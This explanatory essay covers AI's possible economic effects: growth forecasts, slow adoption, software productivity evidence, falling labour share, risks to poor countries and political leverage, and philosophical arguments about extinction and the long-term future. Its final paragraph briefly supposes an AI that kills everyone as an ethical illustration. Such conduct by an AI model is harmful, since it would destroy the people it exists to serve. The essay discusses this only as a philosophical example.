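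Most other forecasts fall between these two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including two from economists at the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects the effects of economic policies. The last column of the table adds up the yearly gains over a decade, except for Penn Wharton, where it shows the forecast's own total.

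| Forecast | Added productivity growth, percentage points a year | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 | 0.7 per cent |
| Penn Wharton | Not given | 1.5 per cent by 2035 |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 6 per cent |
| OECD, 2025, countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 | 4 to 14 per cent |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | 5 to 14 per cent |

The highest of these would raise productivity growth by more than half, but Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. Acemoglu's method can't show whether that will happen, because it adds up savings on existing tasks. It also misses some of the benefits that people care about most. A cure for an untreatable disease doesn't make any current task cheaper, but it could be worth far more than 0.66 per cent of GDP.

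### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Growth could also be slow simply because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, make this their main argument in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A "normal" technology can still be important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), its announcement of a talk by Narayanan, the Berkman Klein Center says he expects the effects to unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

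Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms start using the tool. Narayanan also distinguishes early adoption from adaptation, in which people change what they do because the technology exists. In software, early adopters use AI to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation might mean that everyone has programs tailored to their own needs.

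These stages move at different speeds because different things hold them back. An AI company can train a new model without waiting for its customers to change anything. A product has to work reliably in a particular workplace, and Narayanan stresses that a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful. Adoption then depends on budgets, infrastructure, staff training and law, none of which improve just because the model does. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, citing the essay, reports that many systems in such fields still use statistical tools that are decades old.

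People have tried AI much more quickly than this history suggests, as the rapid spread of ChatGPT to middle-income countries shows. But trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a hospital or factory that reorganises its work around AI takes a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for adaptation. It also concerns when the benefits arrive rather than how large they are. Weak links that people can never automate would limit the benefits, whereas slow adoption alone would only delay them.

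### What the evidence showed by 2026

Software is the best place to look for large gains, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of saved sets of changes (commits) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding unsupervised ones brought it to 180 per cent.

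The gains shrank at every later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but they made only 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy.

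They also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of the new apps found almost no users. Either the extra apps were poor or people need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

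This is strong evidence that faster coding doesn't bring equally faster output, but the size of the gap is less certain. The study counts each release once, however much work it contains, so developers may be putting out better software rather than more of it. It measures quality only indirectly and leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Even the gain in coding speed has not appeared everywhere. They cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

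Companies in other industries report a similar pattern. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, draws on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large companies using AI agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent. About 6 per cent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 per cent of profit and called its effect significant. McKinsey's high performers had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, which fits Narayanan's distinction between adoption and adaptation.

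The survey relies on people's own impressions, and McKinsey sells advice about the problem the survey describes. Profit is also a poor measure of benefit. If AI cuts every company's costs and competition forces them to lower their prices, customers gain and profits may not change. The 37 per cent is the share of companies reporting any effect at all, so it could stay flat while the effects within those companies grew.

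AI has not clearly affected national productivity figures so far. Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from its ordinary ups and downs. This doesn't rule out any of the table's forecasts for the next decade, because an extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be invisible in the data, and even half a point could take years to confirm.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically about 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

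On average, the economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that progress was rapid, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Even then, the economists expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050. If that rate held for 25 years, the economy would end up 55 per cent larger than at 1.7 per cent, a large gain for one generation but far from explosive growth.

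### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

Optimists accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to take over the slow steps too. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so explosive growth is hard to avoid if full automation is possible. Jones and Tonetti largely agree, since growth in their model can also explode once machines have taken over the last weak links, but they disagree with the optimists about how long that will take.

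Even if the optimists are right, growth would look unimpressive for a long time. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all tasks every five years. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation, with ρ at −1, the first tenth raises output by 23 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year. Forty years later, when the share of tasks left to people falls from 20 to 10 per cent, output quadruples in five years, which is 32 per cent a year. AI takes over the same share of tasks in both periods, but by the second, each task left to people is a much tighter bottleneck. Both sides should therefore expect modest gains in the 2020s, and such gains are only weak evidence against a later explosion.

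The pace of growth then depends on how quickly AI automates the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu call slow automation one of the more compelling objections to their view, though they think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. For automation to be that slow, AI that can do everything would have to need far more computing power and data than AI that starts to speed up growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, expects automation to come early enough for growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The post gives 13 per cent as the fastest growth Jones considers for that year, which is higher than in the March draft, though that draft warned that its numbers might change. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that Davidson and colleagues' model also allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast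 enough.

Jones and Tonetti list work that they think people will still do for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Better robots could do the rewiring. Kindergarten teachers would be harder to replace, because parents may want a person there whatever a machine can do. But if parents pay for a human teacher because they prefer one, it is less clear that this limit on automation makes them worse off.

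More capable models alone won't settle the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of it to weak links. Respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues likewise differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

Software could give the earliest sign that bottlenecks are loosening. If AI learned to both review and write code, releases should start to catch up with commits. So far, the gap has grown as newer tools have increased output. The early code-completion tools raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, while all the tools together raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Use of new apps should also rise if the extra software is worth having.

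Across the economy, the clearest sign would be several years of productivity growth well above 2 per cent, since a single good year could be part of an ordinary boom. The rate at which machines take over tasks might be an earlier sign. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, the share of tasks left to people starts out shrinking by 1.7 per cent a year, which would halve it in about 41 years. In their fast scenario, it shrinks by 4 per cent a year, which would halve it in 17. With better records of automation than ChatGPT's answers, economists could tell those rates apart within a decade.

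## Why the gains might not reach most people

The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty. Output in 2023 was about $106 trillion, or roughly $13,000 per person, which is 12 times the extreme poverty line even before allowing for lower prices in poor countries. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimate that cash transfers of $170 billion a year could cut the poverty rate from 12 to 1 per cent in 23 countries with half of the world's poor. They put the cost for the whole world at about 0.3 per cent of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford's business school.

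The estimate accounts for governments not knowing exactly who is poor. They survey a small sample of households, use it to predict living standards from things they can observe, such as what a house is made of, and send more money to households that look poorer. Some of it goes to people who don't need it, so the transfers cost $170 billion, 5.5 times the roughly $31 billion they would cost with perfect information.

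The true cost is probably higher than 0.3 per cent. In a draft from October 2025, Sahoo and colleagues used the old poverty line of $2.15 a day and found that the current $3.00 line costs 1.5 times as much, which would bring the global figure to nearly 0.5 per cent. They also leave out the cost of delivering the money, which could be high in countries at war. But even if the total were several times higher, lack of output would not be the obstacle. If AI doubled world output, a bill of 0.3 per cent would fall to 0.15 per cent, but the world could already afford the 0.3 per cent and isn't paying it.

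Most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 came from economic growth rather than transfers, as poor people's work became more valuable. If AI makes their work less valuable, it could make the world richer without a similar fall in poverty.

### How workers could lose their share of income

Most people share in economic growth through their wages. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that the labour share will fall towards zero once machines can do all human work. They draw on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

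In the past, diminishing returns to capital protected workers. As the rich accumulated machines, each one earned less, and the people who could run them earned more. The standard formula for this is

capital income ÷ labour income = m × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers and m is a constant. Here σ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If it is below 1, extra capital per worker raises the labour share, and if it is above 1, extra capital lowers it. The table shows what happens when capital per worker rises tenfold in an economy where workers start with 60 per cent of income and nothing else changes.

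| After the rise in capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.6 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| Labour share | 94 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Average wage | 2.4 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| Total income from capital | 0.2 times as high | 5.9 times as high |

Most studies of the American economy put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel expect robots and AI to push it well above 1, because robots that don't need people to run them stay useful however many there are. They accept that the labour share could rise for a while if AI is very productive but some important work still needs people, because demand for those people would soar. The bottlenecks that slow growth therefore also protect wages, so the fastest growth may come with the smallest share for workers.

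Once most income comes from capital, people's incomes will depend more on what they own than on what work they can do. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which doesn't help build or run robots.

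The gap could then keep widening, because rich investors can hire better managers and buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Suppose one family has $10 million earning 8 per cent a year, another has $10,000 earning 5 per cent, and both reinvest everything. The first family starts 1,000 times richer and is about 4,000 times richer after 50 years. In the past, falling returns on capital and rising wages worked against this, but under full automation they would not.

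The American labour share was falling long before generative AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a drop from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. Fortune (2026) reports that it reached 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, though the two sources may measure it differently. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the decline mostly came before the AI boom. The figures show that output and profits can grow while workers' share shrinks, but they are not yet evidence of AI's effects.

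### Why a smaller share might not mean lower wages

A worker's living standard depends on the wage, and a smaller share of a much larger total can still be a raise. Autor and Kausik start from the identity

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If the labour share fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the average wage would still rise as long as output per worker grew by more than 50 per cent. One study of 12 rich countries estimates that a 1 per cent fall in the American labour share raises the average wage by about 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. It concludes that the labour share in all 12 countries is above the level at which wages would peak.

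This is good evidence that a falling labour share need not hurt workers, but it covers only modest changes in rich countries. Autor and Kausik's theorem implies that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some labour share above zero, so a fall below that share would reduce them. The theorem also assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few companies have gained the power to charge more, they expect wages to fall too. Average wages can also rise while many people's wages drop, and workers who own little capital would fall further behind its owners even if their own wages rose.

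The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall close to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would require either machines that can replace people perfectly in every task or a stock of capital that grows forever. Capital grows only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward the saver who paid for it. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year because new hardware quickly makes it obsolete. If savers also want 3 per cent, every new machine must return at least 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks returns could easily drop below that, leaving capital with perhaps 70 or 80 per cent of income instead of all of it.

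Albrecht is right that a rising capital share doesn't have to reach 100 per cent. The 33 per cent hurdle is less convincing, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also means that new ones can produce the same output for less money. If capital did take 70 per cent, workers would get 30 per cent, half their share in the example above. Wages could still be high, but ownership would matter far more than it does now.

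People might also keep paying for human work because they want a person to do it. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with the following measure of a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is now the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human service, such as live music. The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human service, but additional machine-made goods are worth less as people get more of them. If prices follow the value of one more unit and L stays at 1, workers receive 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. A mild preference for human service could therefore keep the labour share high when machine-made goods are plentiful.

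Trammell doubts that it will. Land, patented products and natural beaches would stay scarce too, and people might always want to spend more on living longer, as governments might on their armies. Human performers also compete for an audience's time, so better machine-made entertainment could draw people away even if live shows were free. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up only 1.1 per cent of GDP today, and its wages less than 0.6 per cent. If a handful of stars earned most of the money, a high labour share would do little for anyone else. Trammell thinks wages could rise even as the labour share vanishes, but he doesn't rule out wages falling to zero.

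### How poor countries could lose their way to catch up

Cheap labour has been the main advantage of poor countries. Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whom modern equipment could make much more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI and related technologies could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. They expect these technologies to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, and to favour a few winners, mostly in rich countries.

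Saving labour could hurt poor countries whose factories compete on low wages. Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew, and a worker earns $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. If shipping costs $1 per shirt, the poor country can deliver it for $17 less. But if a robot near the customer can sew it for $1.50, the worker in the poor country would have to accept 50 cents an hour to compete. The factory may move, or a company may never build it. A robot factory could still open in a poor country, but it would pay few wages there and its profits might go to foreign owners.

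If AI reduces the need for natural resources, it could hurt the countries that export them by worsening their terms of trade, which are the prices a country gets for its exports relative to the prices it pays for imports. If manufacturers need less copper, for example, its price falls. A country that sells $100 million of copper a year would have only $70 million to spend on imports if the price dropped by 30 per cent. But AI could also make those imports cheaper. If their prices fell by 40 per cent, the $70 million would buy about 17 per cent more than the $100 million did before. The outcome depends on which prices fall more, and therefore on how far the companies that dominate AI can keep their own prices up. In winner-takes-all markets, the profits go to a few countries, while everyone else pays more than the service costs to provide.

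Owning raw materials wouldn't make up for poor countries losing the value of their cheap labour. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 per cent. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, their share of world income would probably stay small for a long time, and foreigners already own much of what lies in poor countries.

The argument is strongest for AI combined with capable robots. Software alone threatens call centres before shirt factories. Many of the poorest countries have few of either, so they mainly stand to lose a future route out of poverty. That would still be a serious loss, and Amodei's dream scenario of 20 per cent growth would require another route.

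### Who uses AI so far

AI use has spread widely, but the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) finds that adoption remains very limited in low-income countries, even as it rises in middle-income ones.

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users after three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. In some high-income countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries close to 5 per cent do. "Developing countries" covers both Brazil and South Sudan, so their combined total can hide how few users there are where extreme poverty is worst.

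UNDP's report takes its title from the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. According to the report, most countries were poor in 1800 and there was almost no income gap between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers had far higher incomes and longer lives. UNDP fears that AI will widen gaps again because countries start with such different levels of connectivity, skills and computing power. The parallel is imperfect because anyone with a phone and a signal can use an American chatbot, whereas a farmer in 1850 could not use a British steam engine from home. But countries grew rich by owning and running the engines, and the figures on users don't measure the equivalent for AI.

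### What happens when governments no longer need workers

People could also lose the political power to demand a share. The usual comparison is with oil-rich states, where the government can pay its soldiers and officials from oil revenue without needing a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to provide schools and hospitals. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that governments and companies that rely on AI revenue will face the same incentive on a larger scale.

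Suppose, for example, that a government spends $10,000 on a child's education and collects an extra $30,000 in tax over the child's career. It would make that investment even if it cared nothing for children. If AI does the work the child would have grown up to do, the extra tax disappears, and only voters, conscience or fear of unrest would give the government a reason to keep the school open. Companies would likewise have no reason to train or pay people they don't need. They would still need customers, but those could be other companies and their owners.

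Drago and Laine call this a breakdown of the social contract, since markets today serve people largely because people both produce and consume. According to one historical theory of democracy, which supports their view, industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise, and political power followed. A ruler with a robotic army might not even need soldiers willing to obey.

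Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier under full automation if democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than wages. They also argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, not only because they are needed to make them, and that societies could deliberately keep some of this power widely shared. The first argument is persuasive, but it assumes that voters keep control, and the intelligence curse puts that in doubt. The second describes a way to give people some security, but humanity is less likely to survive if many people can do great damage.

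The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Pensioners in rich countries also receive income and medical care, although employers no longer need them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. Nobody knows whether that support would last if few people worked.

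The extremely poor already face something close to the problem that Drago and Laine describe. They have no vote in the countries that could most easily pay to end their poverty, and few businesses there depend on their labour. This may be partly why the cost of ending it, 0.3 per cent of world output, goes unpaid.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

Optimists can reply that people benefit from using a technology even if they own none of it. Competition tends to push the price of a digital service towards the cost of providing it, which has been falling for AI. Someone who would have paid $20 for advice and gets it for $1 is $19 better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and it doesn't appear in wages or the labour share. Since AI can run over a phone, it may also spread through poor countries without charity, as phones did, and faster than electricity did.

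The economist Garett Jones takes this reasoning to its limit in a thought experiment, relayed in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), in which AI makes capital so abundant that it becomes free, like air, and its owners earn nothing. The blog describes this as a reductio, not a prediction, and scarce land or energy would probably keep some prices above zero. But it exposes a gap in the gloomier forecasts, because if robots cost almost nothing, owning all of them is worth little.

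A falling labour share doesn't have to make people poorer. If cheap AI makes prices fall faster than wages, workers can buy more even as their share of income shrinks. Falling prices help much less if wages disappear, because people with no income can't buy even cheap goods. Lower prices also don't stop ownership from becoming more unequal.

Across countries, falling prices help people as buyers but not as sellers. Suppose a poor family spends 5 per cent of its money on its phone and half on food. Free phone service would let it buy about 5 per cent more, while a 20 per cent fall in food prices would let it buy 11 per cent more. But if the family grows food for a living, it could lose more income from the lower price than it saves. People without electricity would struggle to use even free AI.

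Falling prices do not protect people against losing political leverage. A free AI tutor might benefit a child whose school the government has closed. But the company that provides the tutor could later withdraw it or start charging, and parents whose work nobody needs would have little to bargain with.

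## What human extinction would take away

People who have not yet benefited from AI might still get a share of the gains later, but extinction would end that chance for everyone. It would kill everyone alive, prevent future people from living, and cut short projects that past generations began. Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people and the unfinished projects are also losses, and on some views these matter far more than the deaths.

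### The people alive now

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that sudden extinction would cut the average person's life short by about 40 years. For 8 billion people, that is 320 billion years of life. Each percentage point of extinction risk therefore means an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of 3.2 billion years, equivalent to 80 million people losing 40 years each. By comparison, about 64 million people die in an ordinary year, and many of them are old and lose far fewer than 40 years.

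The figure of 40 years assumes that people keep living about as long as they do now. If Amodei is right that lifespans could double to 150 years, each person might lose another 75 years, and the total would rise to about 920 billion years. Any other benefits AI could bring to people now alive would add to what they would lose through extinction.

Bostrom put a loss of 40 years of life per person in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If that were the only loss, preventing extinction would be very important, but it would have to compete with other good causes on how much each dollar achieves.

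### The people who would never live

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes the passage to explain why extinction is unlike other disasters.

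Counting only deaths supports the majority view. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million. Parfit disagreed because survivors could rebuild. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into one day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

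Parfit's ranking depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. If that chance is p, the smaller war destroys a fraction 1 − p of the expected future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining p. When the future is much larger than the present, Parfit is right only if p is above one half. Bostrom finds it natural to expect that people would eventually rebuild, even after a complete collapse. But if the chance were only 10 per cent, the smaller war would destroy 90 per cent of the expected future, and the majority would be right.

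Bostrom estimates the size of that future under several assumptions. He gets his lowest estimate by assuming that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. That is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The table gives his larger estimates in lives of the same length.

| Assumption | Potential future lives |
|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 10^16 |
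| Biological humans settle the reachable universe | 10^32 |
| Most future minds run on computers | 10^52 |

The lowest estimate is still 1.25 million future lives for every person alive today. This is how many lives are possible, and humanity may not last long enough to reach that number. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, and humans have been around for some 200,000. Even if humanity lasted only another 800,000 years, with a billion people alive at a time, there would be 8 trillion more lives, a thousand times the present population.

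To compare these lives with present ones, Bostrom assumes that they would be worth living, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On these assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, even if people never left Earth.

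Bostrom gives his estimate for minds on computers only a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposes that existential risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. On his figures, this reduction is worth 10^30 lives, though the paper gives 10^20, apparently by mistake. An error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion. That is a reason for caution, because it means the conclusion rests almost entirely on the rule that people should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values. Bostrom accepts that under this rule, the smallest cut in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Many people would reject the rule for that reason, and philosophers call the problem fanaticism.

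### Why safety can matter more than speed

A very large future also seems to be a reason to hurry. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each. We would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling it. By that reasoning, speeding up technology could do more good than almost anything else.

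Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay costs only a small part of the future and extinction costs all of it. Suppose that humanity has a chance P of surviving to settle the stars, that the settlements could last until T years from now, and that their start is delayed by D years. If each year is equally valuable, the expected value is proportional to

P × (T − D)

If T is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the total. Raising P by one percentage point makes up for at least that long a delay. If P started at 50 per cent, the same increase would make up for a delay of nearly 20 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

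The preference for safety doesn't depend on such long periods. If civilisation could last only 10,000 years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about a century, and people could realistically cause delays of only years or decades. But in the formula, everyone who dies during the delay counts as a tiny part of the total. People now alive have much more reason to want speed, so how much risk they should accept for earlier benefits is a separate question.

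Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delaying expansion, but the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually mean the loss from never expanding at all.

### What past generations would lose

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives other reasons to prevent extinction. People in the past began projects that no single generation could finish, such as ending war, building a just world and understanding the universe. Ord argues that extinction would betray the trust our ancestors placed in us and might "wrong not only the people of the future, but the people of the past" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*). It would also end any chance to acknowledge and make up for past injustices.

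The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, makes a related argument without counting future lives. He sees the future of humanity as a network of shared projects that includes science, art, a better society and the lives of people's children and grandchildren. Living people care about these projects, so extinction can be a loss even if people who never exist lose nothing.

The size of that loss is harder to judge. A mason who dies before his cathedral is finished doesn't suffer if nobody completes it. Some inherited projects, such as conquering neighbouring countries, should also be abandoned. And a few million people might be enough to keep science and art going, so an argument from shared projects gives a reason to keep humanity alive but little reason to want 10^16 people.

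Ord also argues that a generation that neglected the danger, risking the whole future for its own convenience, would show humanity to be imprudent and impatient, whether or not disaster followed. His last reason for protecting humanity is that we may be the only beings in the universe able to understand it and to protect other life, though nobody knows whether we are.

### Permanent loss without extinction

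Bostrom defines existential risk to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. He uses "technological maturity" to mean having nearly as much productive power and control over nature as possible.

| Type of catastrophe | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A war kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A lasting global regime blocks new technology |
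| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of its potential | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | A good start later goes permanently wrong | A hostile alien civilisation arrives |

A dictatorship that fell after 50 years would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense, however many people it killed, because later generations could recover. But one that used AI to put down every challenge might last indefinitely. Similarly, people can correct an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as long as they keep some power to change it, but if a few owners of AI could block every correction, most of humanity's potential might go to waste.

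In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the quality of the future deserves about as much attention as survival. He measures survival by S, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and flourishing by F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is S × F.

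To illustrate, he sets S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. The problem of flourishing is therefore 36 times as large. In general, the ratio is

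S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

This ratio is very sensitive to F. With S at 80 per cent, it falls to 4 if F is 50 per cent and to 1 if F is 80 per cent. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend a low F by arguing that a great future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. They define the best feasible future as one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the possibilities. A world like ours without its obvious flaws, and with plenty of everything people now want, might still fall far below that standard.

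Someone who wants AI to end poverty and disease has reason to be wary of this scale, because a world that had ended both might still score very low. On the view that everyone should have enough, such a world would already have achieved most of what matters. F is low only if further improvements would still be enormously valuable once everyone is comfortable, which people can reasonably disagree about.

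MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest objection to his view. A problem that is 36 times as large is no better to work on if progress is 36 times as hard. He therefore claims only that flourishing and survival have roughly similar priority. He suggests working to prevent extreme concentrations of power and to give advanced AI good values. Both might also help humanity survive, so the choice between the two goals may be less sharp in practice than in the numerical comparison.

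### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and it cannot be worse for a person who never exists. The loss from extinction would then exclude the 10^16 future lives and include only the 320 billion years of life that living people would lose, plus anything the dead would lose.

The strictest version of this view implies that a policy could leave the world of 2200 badly polluted without harming anyone living then, provided their lives were still worth living. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it also changes who is born. The people living with the pollution would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so the pollution has not made them worse off. Most people still think the policy harmful, which suggests that the interests of future people matter even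 when nobody can say who they will be. But this doesn't settle the question of extinction, because a polluted world still has people in it who suffer from the pollution.

The impersonal view, which counts future wellbeing no matter who has it, also has a problem. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows how seemingly harmless steps can lead to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one.

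Suppose 100 people each have a wellbeing of 100. Many people would say that adding another 100 people at 50, whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else, doesn't make the world worse. Moving all 200 people to 80 then looks like an improvement, because the worse-off half gains 30 each and the better-off half loses only 20. Repeating both steps doubles the population and lowers the shared level of wellbeing by a fifth each time. After 20 rounds, there are about 105 million people with a wellbeing of roughly 1 each. If each round improves the world, this final population is better than the original 100 people.

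Parfit did not think the argument forced anyone to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. One can reject it and still think a long, happy future is better than none. But Bostrom's calculation assumes that a million good lives are worth a million times as much as one, and this assumption leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who gives up simple addition to avoid that conclusion should also be less sure that extinction is a million times worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom replies that only some significant part of what is valuable needs to add up this way.

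Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts just the last two, because only they give particular people grounds for complaint. By that reasoning, an AI that killed everyone would enormously wrong its victims, but extinction might wrong no one if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

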